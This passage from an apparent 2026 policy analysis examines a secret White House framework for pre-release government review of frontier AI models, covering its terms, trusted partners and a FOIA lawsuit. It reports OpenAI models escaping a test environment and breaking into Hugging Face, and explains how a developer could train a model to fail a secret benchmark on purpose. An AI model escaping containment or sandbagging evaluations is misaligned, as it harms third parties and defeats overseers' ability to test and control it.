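According to Noqta, the two sticking points were the threshold and the length of the review. Noqta is a weak source, but the claim is plausible because those two terms largely determine how much a review burdens a company.

The order's 30-day cap has little effect until both sides agree on when the 30 days begin. They could begin when the company hands over the model or when the testers have it running on a secure system, and those dates might be days or weeks apart.

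Developers also keep changing a model until they release it, and sometimes afterwards, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier to Fable 5. The 30-day limit would have no effect if every change restarted it, but if no change did, the government might test a different model from the one customers receive. A reasonable rule would distinguish small changes from large ones, but the two sides would have to agree on which changes count as large.

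The order sets no limit on the wait between the partners' access and the public release. The Chinese paraphrase of the Financial Times article mentions reference points for the release process and launch schedule as well as for the review, so the negotiators may have been discussing this wait too. Méndez notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A company doing that has to tell investors something about when its next product will ship, which is much easier if the length of the delay is known.

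### Which tests would come before a release

The order's classified benchmark measures what a model can do in cyber operations. The dispute over Fable 5 was about whether the safeguards worked, and the benchmark would not have shown how easily a user could get around them. If the negotiators were discussing standards for safety tests before release, those standards would have filled this gap in the order.

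Such standards need a pass mark, but the negotiators probably had no numerical precedent for one, and the jailbreak scale was still a draft. Noqta claims that officials set a pass mark in June, when Commerce lifted the controls on condition that Anthropic's filters stop policy violations more than 99% of the time. The terms that the New York Times reported from Lutnick's letter include no such figure. The 99% comes from Anthropic's narrower claim about how well its new classifier stops Amazon's technique.

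They also had to consider who would run the tests, and in what order. A company knows its own model best but has an interest in the result. The NSA can test for attacks that it will not describe to a company, but it needs cleared staff and secure computers to do so. If CAISI ran a short unclassified check first, most models could skip the longer classified tests. But CAISI would then be screening for capabilities that the NSA might not have fully described to it.

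### Who would get early access in the United States

Officials and companies were already choosing trusted partners together while they negotiated. The evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is seeking records about the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld documents. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages to AI companies, dated from June 25 to September 17, that name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it is withholding them because the names come from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received.

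The companies submitted lists of customers, and the government told them which ones it accepted. The first message has the same date as Altman's memo about approval "customer by customer". The index also uses the order's term, "covered model", for messages sent more than a month before the threshold was due. Officials were either already applying the order's categories in June or added the label later.

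The participants could have kept this method of checking each customer or replaced it with general criteria. Individual checks give officials the most control and could catch a front company, but they take time and require developers to tell the government who their clients are. A rule that admitted, for example, every American bank or hospital above a certain size would be faster and easier to plan around, but it would also let in some organisations with poor security, and an intruder could steal access from them.

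Starting from customer lists also favours organisations that already buy from the developer. Many rural hospitals and community banks do not, though the order is partly about helping them. Outsiders cannot check how far this happened because, as Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) points out, the government has published neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them.

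### Access abroad and the worry about military intelligence

Foreign access was the issue furthest outside the order's scope, but the negotiators could hardly avoid it after Commerce's nationality rule had taken two models off the market. The alternatives were a rule based on country, which is simple but would treat a German hospital the same as a German subsidiary of a Chinese company, or approval of each foreign customer, which is slower.

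According to the 金融界 account, the framework might extend to American allies and become a basis for international coordination. This could mean that companies in allied countries would qualify as trusted partners, or that allied governments would test models themselves or accept American results. There was already a precedent for allied testing, since the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Altman had called for a common global framework for assessing capabilities and risks.

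Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026) reports that Britain and the EU were adjusting their approaches to testing at the end of July, and that the designers of those approaches expected any American framework to be only a start. Without some agreement between governments, a developer could face several reviews of the same model. Governments could save time by recognising each other's results, but an ally would then have to accept results from a classified American benchmark that it might not be allowed to see.

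The stated reason for controlling access was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might misuse advanced AI. A service with access to a model like Mythos could use it to find unknown flaws in American software and write working attacks. It could get that access through a front company, a compromised account or an employee of a legitimate customer, without stealing the model itself. The danger is greatest in the first weeks, before defenders have used the same model to find and patch the flaws. This is the best argument for giving trusted partners a head start and for checking who they are.

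US export regulations also have a separate rule on "military-intelligence" users in certain countries, which lets Commerce require licences for items that otherwise need none. The phrase, which Lutnick had also used in his June letter, may therefore reflect the power Commerce was using as much as officials' suspicions about a China-linked group.

Controls on American models could only slow such an intelligence service down, since Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7 could already find some of the same flaws. Once a limited preview ends and the model is on general release, the service can also try to sign up like anyone else. Protection then depends on the developer's safeguards and on how well the developer monitors its users.

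### From the missed announcement to the July draft

The week of July 6 passed without an announcement. The mood improved after GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) found companies and the government praising each other for their cooperation on July 10, but it also describes a behind-the-scenes scramble that experts thought the government could have avoided. On July 14 the administration launched Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, which another part of the June order had called for, but the release standards had still not appeared.

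The date had come from unnamed sources, so the White House had broken no public promise. Once both companies' models were back on sale, there was also less pressure to finish before the August 1 deadline. The agencies also had to agree with each other, and in mid-June they had still been arguing about who should lead. They probably did not yet have a text they could all accept when the Financial Times' sources described the talks as advanced.

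A draft existed by late July. ONCD sent it to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider, a legal blog. The three compete directly and wanted different laws, but they evidently agreed on enough to send the government one set of changes. The White House has published neither the draft nor the edits, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies asked for shorter reviews, better protection of their secrets or something else. It is also unclear whether other developers had a similar chance to comment.

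On July 29, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that a final version was close. The open questions were still the exact review process, what counted as a frontier model and whether the arrangement was truly voluntary. The first two had been on the agenda four weeks earlier. The government's index dates the finished seven-page document to July 31.

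Press reports conflict on how much of the framework the companies had seen by early August. Fortune (2026) cites Politico's report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. But on August 4, before that day's White House meeting with the industry, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had "yet to see details of the framework".

Both reports could be accurate if Semafor's sources meant the finished text. Officials may have changed the draft after receiving the companies' edits and shown nobody the result before the meeting. The accounts of the draft do not mention Meta, so Semafor's statement may have been entirely true for that company. Politico's version is more specific, since it identifies the companies and what they did with the text. Most likely, three companies commented on a draft and then waited to find out which of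 their changes the government had accepted.

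## The August framework and its use since

On Monday, August 3, a White House official announced that the framework had been complete by its August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reports this but gives no details of the framework's contents. The official told Axios that the government was dealing with "many more" companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three that had commented on the draft in July. Some of the other companies came to the White House the next day to hear what was in the framework.

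### The White House meeting of August 4

According to SmarterX's summary of a New York Times report, staff from roughly a dozen companies attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, adds that various smaller companies took part.

Some attendees seem not to have heard the details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* mentions several meetings that day, which may explain why some attendees missed that discussion. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that saw it have been working largely from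 memory, as Axios reported in September.

Nolan writes that the companies agreed to the arrangement, but it is unclear what they agreed to. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements after the meeting and that no participant has publicly described a final one. Both sides signed CAISI's earlier testing agreements, but the August agreement may have been only a general willingness to take part.

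Two people familiar with the meeting told Mitchell of the Daily Signal that some in the industry felt they had received little guidance on how the framework would work. Others said this was because the framework would keep changing with the technology. Semafor reported that officials also promised the companies a public event about the framework later in August but did not plan to publish the framework itself.

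### The reported terms

Everything known about the terms comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards. Their accounts mostly agree but are short, and some of the wording is ambiguous.

Axios reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses a national security risk. "Closed-source" here means that the developer does not release the model's trained parameters. Neither Axios' sources nor Nolan's could point to a clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

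The June order counts only cyber capabilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), which cites three people familiar with the framework, also describes it as vetting cybersecurity risks. "National security risk" could include other dangers, such as biological ones, but the phrase is therefore more likely to be loose wording than a decision to test for them.

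"State-of-the-art" matters more in practice. Taken literally, it sets a threshold that rises with the best model of the day. Whether it covers Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in late July, depends on how strictly the term is read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated July 24, concludes that it is not more capable overall than Fable 5. A strict reading would exclude Opus 5 because a better model was already on sale, while a looser one would include any model with similar capabilities. One of Axios' sources still summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean" five weeks after the meeting.

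All the accounts agree that the framework leaves out open-weight models. According to Axios, it also includes an explicit statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released. Mitchell reported that officials told the companies the framework might later cover open-weight models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy described the framework as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and said it was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. Nolan reported that some American developers of open-weight models did not know whether they could still volunteer a model for review, or what a review would mean for them.

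The review lasts up to 30 days, as in the order. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions. This partly addresses the problem of models changing during the review, because a nearly finished model is likely to change less. However, the government then sees the model after the developer has planned its launch, when there is the least time to fix serious problems. If officials prefer to test late, it is also harder for them to tell companies early whether a model is covered, as companies wanted.

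During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during this period, but did not say whose employees. Nolan takes the phrase to mean that the developer's staff would lose some access to their model while the government tested it. If she is right, this restriction goes well beyond the order. Developers use unreleased models for their own work. In that summer's worst known incident, in July, OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased, escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

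The phrase could also refer mainly to government employees. The order requires safeguards against theft by insiders when a developer gives the government access, and the usual ones are secure storage, logs and a short list of authorised users. A developer would probably want those terms before handing over its most valuable product. Nolan writes only that the wording "seems to suggest" limits on company staff.

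Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. In mid-August, the White House was still working out what NIST and CISA would do, while its Office of Science and Technology Policy was developing testing standards, according to Campus Technology.

In one of their July edits, the three companies asked to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House accepted this, according to Campus Technology's summary of Politico's reporting. In an A/B test, a developer gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. Without this concession, a developer might have had to ask officials before testing each small variation. How much the concession allows depends on how many users a test can include, because a large enough test of a new model would amount to releasing it before the review.

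### The July agenda and the August terms compared

The table compares the reported agenda of the July talks with what companies heard in August.

| Subject | On the agenda in July | Reported in August | State of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned separately | Exempt | Settled for now |
| Other models covered | Threshold for a frontier model | State-of-the-art closed models that pose a national security risk | Vague |
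| Length of review | How long a review may take | Up to 30 days | Settled, apart from when the 30 days begin |
| Version to submit | Not mentioned | As close to release as possible | Guidance only |
| Release schedule | Reference points for the launch | No limit known on the wait after the review | Unknown |
| Safety tests | Tests to complete before release | A classified cyber benchmark, with no known pass mark | Unknown |
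| Reviewers | CAISI and the NSA expected to help | Officials from several agencies | Vague |
| Early access in the US | Rules on who can use the models | Trusted partners, with no known criteria | Unknown |
| Access abroad | Rules that might extend to allies | Unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners | Unknown |

The 30-day period is the only number the participants are known to have settled in the talks, and it was already in the order. The exemption for open-weight models is the clearest new decision, and it was not on the reported agenda. Nvidia, a leading American developer of such models, may have had some influence on that decision. Its staff attended the August meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the week before. No report directly connects those conversations with the exemption.

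The seven-page document may contain many of the unknown rules. However, the companies that read it were still asking some of the same questions in September, which suggests that it does not answer them.

### One model's path to release

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a closed model that finds software flaws better than anything on the market, and it wants to release the model to the public on June 30, 2027. The order and the reported terms would lead it through seven steps:

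1. The developer asks the government whether the model is covered. The NSA director decides, using the classified benchmark and threshold. Not public: the threshold, which office to contact, how long an answer takes and whether the developer can appeal.
2. The developer submits a version close to the one it plans to sell. Not public: how much it can change the model afterwards without starting again.
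3. The model goes into a high-security environment, where logs record every user. Not public: whether the government or the developer runs that environment, and whose employees lose access.
4. Officials test the model for up to 30 days. Not public: which agencies take part, which tests they run, whether they switch off the safeguards and what counts as passing.
5. Officials tell the developer as much as they think appropriate about the results. Not public: what they expect the developer to do if the results are alarming.
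6. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who receive the model early. Not public: the criteria, and how long the partners have the model to themselves.
7. The developer releases the model to everyone. Not public: whether it should wait for a signal from the government or can launch as soon as the earlier steps are over.

The developer would have trouble even working out when to start. If the partners need 14 days to fix their software, they must have the model by June 16. The government must have it by May 17 if its 30 days come before the partners' access, as in the order, or by May 31 if the 30 days run up to the public release, as most accounts of the framework have it. Both government deadlines assume that the NSA has already confirmed that the model is covered.

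The fifth step matters most if the tests go badly. The framework gives officials no power to stop a launch, but they have other powers. In June, Commerce imposed export controls the day after officials heard about a single jailbreak. A developer would not know during a review whether a worrying result would lead to a conversation, a request for a limited preview or a letter like the one Anthropic received.

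The last step could repeat the confusion over whether GPT-5.6 had needed permission to launch. A fixed end date would avoid this, because the developer could then launch without anyone's approval. The reported terms come close to that but set no known time limit on the partner stage.

The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that their advanced models cause before release, according to Axios. The EU requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but Congress has passed no equivalent law. If officials see a model only when it is nearly ready for launch, they may know little about how it behaved in the preceding months.

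### Reviews since July

Google went through a review while the agencies were still writing the framework. On July 21, it said it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it, as Forlini reports. Google already had a testing agreement with CAISI, so it did not need the framework for this. Google did not say in its statement how long officials had access, what they tested or whether it changed anything as a result.

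OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, was the first obvious candidate for the framework after it was complete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy, a level GPT-5.6 had not reached. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

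OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model's hacking ability. In one, OpenAI's experts told Astra to compromise a widely used browser and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and after 12 more it had adapted the attack to the official release. In another test, it found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. Irregular, a private security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any of Irregular's fully hardened targets.

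A closed model with these results should count as both "state-of-the-art" and a "national security risk", however those terms are defined. If the framework did not apply to Astra, it is hard to see which model it would apply to.

OpenAI released Astra in stages, much as the order envisages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, reportedly including the US government. It had also slowed the release for more safety testing once it realised that Astra might reach the Critical level.

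Approved partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before everyone else. For Astra, OpenAI planned a shorter wait for the version with safeguards and set no public date for the rest. This resembles Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It shortens the delay for most customers, because they don't need to wait for defenders to finish their work, but it also relies more on the safeguards in the version everyone can use.

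It is much less clear how far the government influenced any of this. The safety overview lists the seven most important points about the launch, and none of them is a government review. The system card names Irregular and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, as outside testers and gives their scores. OpenAI could not publish scores from a government review on a classified benchmark. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) predicted in June that companies would continue to submit models while the results stayed largely private.

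Some of OpenAI's internal precautions also resemble the framework's reported terms. The company encrypted its copies of Astra, tightened access to them, and restricted the model's use for an initial period before letting more staff use it as a coding agent. OpenAI attributes these measures to its own safety policy and the Hugging Face break-in, which would be enough to explain them without the framework.

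Protect Democracy sued for the framework's records on September 1, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains, and the lawsuit provides better evidence of the government's continued involvement. In the government's index of withheld records, the messages clearing trusted partners continue until September 17, two weeks after Astra's release. Officials were therefore still approving lists of organisations, as they had for GPT-5.6, more than six weeks after completing a framework that was supposed to replace improvisation. The messages may concern Astra's full version, another company's model or both.

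Neither the order nor the reported terms require a developer to disclose a review. A system card can confirm that government testers had access to a model, but if the card or launch announcement doesn't mention a review, the developer may have skipped it or taken part without disclosing it. This also applies to the frontier models released later in the autumn, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

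Developers might have reasons to publicize a government review or to keep quiet about it. A government test could reassure customers, and Anthropic was keen to quote CAISI's praise of its safeguards in July. But a company that advertises one review invites questions if it releases its next model without one. Some agreements with the government may also forbid disclosure, since the order asks for nondisclosure terms, though these are meant to protect the developer's secrets.

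### The framework in the autumn

The framework document existed in August, but developers still lacked working procedures more than a month later. In September, Axios' sources did not know how a company should approach the government, who would review its model or what counted as a covered frontier model. A White House official said the administration was continuing to work with industry on "implementation".

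Smaller companies were in a worse position. Many with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, but a company that had not attended the briefings could not reliably check. Semafor reported in August that such firms might not volunteer for a review because they knew too little about it.

The document was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unknown which models the document covered and who had access to it. He also asked whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a new question that mattered particularly to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had already tested Anthropic's models.

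## The case for a voluntary review with unpublished rules

The administration has defended the framework mostly by contrasting it with regulation. In its June fact sheet, the White House criticised President Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and said it was working "hand-in-hand with American industry" to get the "best and safest tech" into use quickly. It has said much less about why the rules should be secret. Some critics support testing models before release and object only to the secrecy, so the review and the secrecy need separate arguments.

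### Speed

The framework document is dated July 31, about two months after Trump signed the order on June 2. Congress rarely works that fast, even on a cybersecurity law that industry groups want. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. As Protect Democracy recounts in a court filing, the act lapsed in September 2025, and Congress restored it about six weeks later and has since kept it in force through short extensions. In August 2026 the Senate voted to extend it until December 11, while the House passed a spending bill that did not extend it. The senator who chairs the responsible committee refused to advance a longer renewal without unrelated policy changes.

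In that case, Congress only had to renew an existing law. A new law on frontier models would have to settle which models it covers, who tests them and what happens to state laws, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disagree about much of this. The framework came too late for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but it was complete before OpenAI released Astra in September, and a new law almost certainly would not have been ready by then.

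The 2015 act also shows that a voluntary programme may still need Congress. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, relies on the act's protections, and a senior official said at its launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Companies are less willing to volunteer information if they could be sued for it, and an executive order cannot give them immunity.

The administration finished the document before it had worked out the process. In September, companies still did not know whom to contact or how a review would work.

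### Room to change the rules

The abilities that worry officials change every few months. OpenAI's models were below the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability in June and had reached it by September. A law written in June around what Mythos Preview could do might have needed amending by the autumn. Officials can revise a seven-page document much more easily, and they told companies in August that they expected to. If open-weight models became as dangerous as the best closed ones, for instance, officials could end the exemption without waiting for a vote.

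Congress could get much of the same flexibility by passing a law that lets an agency set the thresholds. The pace of AI progress is therefore a good reason to keep technical details out of the law, but a weaker reason not to pass one.

### A head start for defenders

One stated purpose of early access under the order is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Anthropic showed in April that a company could organise such access itself, so the administration's argument depends on what the government adds.

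A government review can add knowledge that a developer lacks. The developer may not know which of its customers a foreign intelligence service has already hacked, or which small supplier would cause the most damage if it failed. The government can also use Gold Eagle to share information about the flaws that partners find, so that organisations without early access benefit too.

This part of the arrangement also has the best evidence of actual use. The 28 withheld messages that cleared trusted partners are emails and one Commerce Department letter, totaling 46 pages, according to Bot Mutiny. Officials handled these requests repeatedly for nearly three months, which is consistent with a working process. The index does not show how quickly officials answered or whether the partners fixed more flaws as a result.

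### An alternative to improvisation

In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to the government, and OpenAI told its staff about the limited preview two days before it began. Forlini thought the August discussions were probably meant to formalise dealings of this kind. For a company planning a launch, a procedure with a 30-day limit is better than an open-ended negotiation with several departments, even if it dislikes some of the steps. This is true whether or not the government is right about the risk, because a company can plan around tests it thinks are pointless.

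However, the framework makes the government predictable only if officials keep to it. Commerce imposed export controls in June without any review process, and nothing in the order or the reported terms prevents it from doing so again halfway through a review. Uncertainty about when the 30 days begin also reduces the benefit.

### Support from companies and outsiders

Sam Altman prefers funding testing infrastructure to creating a formal approval system, and there is a good argument for his position. An approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and testing frontier models' hacking abilities takes skilled people, secure computers and, for classified work, security clearances. If the government requires approval before it has enough of these, models will wait in a queue or pass after a superficial check. Money for testing would improve reviews whether or not approval is required.

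Altman also had a commercial reason to oppose an approval system, since it could delay OpenAI's products. But he had accepted government testing if it was understandable, fair and quick. Outsiders cannot judge whether unpublished rules meet any of those conditions. OpenAI supported a voluntary framework and Anthropic cooperated with it, but that does not mean they defended keeping the rules secret.

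BGR, a lobbying firm that mainly considers how a policy affects business, called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point" in a memo, while acknowledging that some would object to the 30 days. But its managing director, Sean Cooksey, warned in the same memo that fears that the voluntary system would later become mandatory "remain".

The government also had some support from people who wanted stricter oversight. In a May 11 letter to Trump, before he had signed anything, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) praised the reported plan to screen frontier models before release. The group wanted to move beyond a "voluntary, developer-led oversight regime", so it was not endorsing the approach Trump later chose. But it agreed with the administration that the government should test these models.

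### What secrecy can protect

The order classifies the cyber benchmark and the threshold with good reason. Publishing them would guide attackers and help developers avoid a review by scoring low on purpose. A developer that had the exact tasks could train a model to fail or refuse them while leaving its general hacking ability almost unchanged, so the test would miss the kind of model it was designed to find. Keeping the tasks secret makes this much harder, although a developer could still guess at them.

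The White House fact sheet describes the benchmark as one "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies would have some access to it. If they could run it repeatedly, they could learn a lot about the threshold even without seeing the tasks. To prevent that, the government would have to limit how often companies could run the benchmark, or run the tests itself.

The reasons for hiding the benchmark do not apply equally to everything else in a review.

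| Information | How someone could misuse it | Case for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and threshold | Copying attacks, or training a model to score just below the threshold | Strong |
| Details of how the government stores a model | Planning a theft | Strong |
| Names of trusted partners | Breaking into a partner to reach an unreleased model | Strong until the general release, weaker afterwards |
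| Criteria for choosing partners | Setting up a front company that appears to qualify | Moderate, since officials can still check each applicant |
| Which office to contact, when the 30 days begin and how to appeal | No obvious misuse | Weak |

The government could publish most of the last two rows and withhold the rest. Companies would then know what to do without attackers learning much of use. CAISI had set a precedent by publishing reports on its model reviews before the June pause that Gizmodo recounted.

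### The official explanation

The order does not make the framework classified, and in August the White House did not cite classification as its reason for keeping the framework private. On August 3, an official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the administration was "going to broadcast them to everyone". The official was right that the White House may keep the document private, since the order does not require publication, as Axios pointed out the next day. But the official did not explain what harm publication would do. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the White House did not respond when asked for its reasons.

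A better defence would be that officials expected to keep changing the framework and did not want every version to start a public fight. Governments often negotiate in private for this reason. But the White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete, so officials were no longer just negotiating. They could also have published it with a warning that it would change, as agencies often do with guidance.

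Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The combination is a problem because the only pressure on companies to comply is whatever officials apply in private. The government can enforce compulsory rules, and if voluntary rules are public, companies have some reason to follow them because customers, investors and journalists can see whether they do.

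Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared AI companies to banks. He argued, as quoted in Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation and that savers need to know banks meet strong standards. The comparison supports publishing the rules but not necessarily the results. American bank regulators publish their rules but keep their examination ratings of individual banks confidential. An AI framework could also publish its procedure and keep the scores private.

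The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) made a more technical objection on August 10. It argued that a hidden evaluation framework does nothing to help investigators work out whether the model or the way someone set it up is at fault when a problem occurs, and that outsiders would not learn the reasoning behind any result.

### The coalition letters

Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies sent the first of their two open letters on July 30. It was about the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face, an incident the group called a clear "warning shot". According to Rocco, the coalition asked for an independent investigation and wanted the government to use the findings to add to the June order a clear, rules-based process for assessing risk. The letter was not a protest against secrecy, because no one had yet reported that the framework would stay private. Less than a week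 after the letter, the White House confirmed to companies that it had a process but would not publish it.

The second letter, of September 9, did ask for publication. Its 28 signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation, the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions of the framework for confidentiality or national security, but they wanted it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress needed to see the framework while considering its own rules, and they worried that secrecy would favour the largest AI companies.

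The signatories overstated the framework's reach when they wrote that it carried the power to deny the public access to a model. The order gives officials no such power. Their mistake, if it is one, is hard to avoid while the framework's text is secret. The administration could most easily prove that the framework is as mild as officials say by publishing it.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy had already tried to get the document through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records and allows agencies to withhold them only under specific exemptions. On August 7 it sent requests to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that handles export controls. It asked each for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority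 for the framework, and for the same information about Gold Eagle.

ONCD answered on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The Treasury and the Commerce bureau did not respond in time to the request for faster handling, and the science office asked Protect Democracy to resubmit its request another way. On September 1 the group sued all four in the federal district court in Washington.

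Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) expressly excludes the classified benchmark and threshold from its request. The group wanted the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture", including how officials decide who gets early access. It asked the court to order the agencies to finish their searches by September 15 and hand over the records by September 30, with an explanation for anything they withheld.

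The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that a court can issue before it has decided a case. Such orders are uncommon in freedom-of-information cases, as the group acknowledged, because a requester can usually wait. It cited earlier cases in which judges had ordered quick releases to inform a current public debate, including one in 2006 about President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping programme. It gave several reasons why the records would soon lose their value:

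- Congress was deciding whether to renew the 2015 act on which Gold Eagle relied.
- Developers were releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months, and each one might go through a review under rules that nobody outside could examine.
- California legislators, investors and independent evaluators were about to make decisions that the framework might affect.

The group's best argument about safety is that independent evaluators need to see the framework. On August 26, about six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what had gone wrong. The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' work. Other developers could learn from both, but they could not find out whether the government tested for the same failure. They might therefore repeat its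 tests, or skip tests they wrongly assumed it had run.

The comparison is limited because a report on a past attack mostly describes weaknesses that people are already fixing, while a list of future tests would show what the government was and was not checking. Officials could still name the broad kinds of failure they test for without revealing any of the tasks.

### The government's answer

The science office produced its first documents quickly, releasing 132 pages by mid-September, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the office's head, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

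On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms companies received for Gold Eagle, the documents identifying trusted partners and the records on legal authority. The two sides also reached an agreement that month, which seems to have replaced a quick ruling on the injunction.

The government replied to the narrower request on October 30. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published in November, describes this as a refusal "despite an agreement". The government had probably agreed only to search for the documents and respond by a certain date, not to hand them over. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, had told Marcus in September that she expected to agree on a "production schedule", and agencies can normally still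 claim exemptions under such schedules.

Apart from the 28 messages about trusted partners, the government listed two documents. One is the seven-page framework, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The other is a draft executive order from May 24, three days after the cancelled signing ceremony. In it, ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel discuss legal authority. The government offered this draft as its record of the legal basis for both the framework and Gold Eagle.

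If this is the only relevant record, officials may never have written a separate legal analysis of the finished framework. That would be reasonable if the government only makes requests, because it needs little legal authority to ask, but harder to justify if companies could not really refuse.

The government's reasons for withholding the framework are easier to challenge than its reasons for withholding the partners' names. The government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and cites Exemption 1 of the act, which applies only to properly classified information. But its own official had described the framework as unclassified in August. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, the document may contain some classified passages, or the government may have classified it later. An agency can classify a record after someone requests it, but only under stricter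 conditions.

It also cites Exemption 3, which covers information that another law keeps confidential. The law it relies on is the 2015 act, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. Customer lists that companies submitted for security purposes might qualify, but it is less obvious how a procedure written by the government would. Exemption 5 protects officials' internal deliberations, among other things. It usually works better for drafts than for finished policies, and showing a document to outside companies can weaken the claim. But the government also invokes a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover finished documents.

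Its claim that it could not separate out even one releasable passage is the hardest to believe. The act requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The framework presumably repeats some terms from Section 3 of the order, such as the 30-day limit and the role of trusted partners, which are already public in the Federal Register.

The government also cites Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, for the 28 messages because it chose the partners from companies' customer lists. This claim is stronger because AI companies have good reason to hide their customers from competitors, and some partners would become targets if attackers knew they had an unreleased model. But neither reason justifies hiding the criteria for choosing partners.

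Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these claims by November 6. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, so Protect Democracy could lose on the framework even if the classification looks odd. But the act lets a judge read disputed records in private, and the framework is only seven pages long.

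## The case that secret government review harms competition

Protect Democracy and the groups behind the September letter want the government to oversee AI companies openly. Free-market critics worry more about the oversight itself. They argue that officials who review models under rules few people can read may decide which companies succeed, even without meaning to. Some of these critics are close to the administration and made this argument before the framework existed.

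### The cost of delay

David Sacks lobbied Trump against the May draft. According to Gizmodo's summary of Politico's reporting, he argued that AI companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary framework would someday become mandatory.

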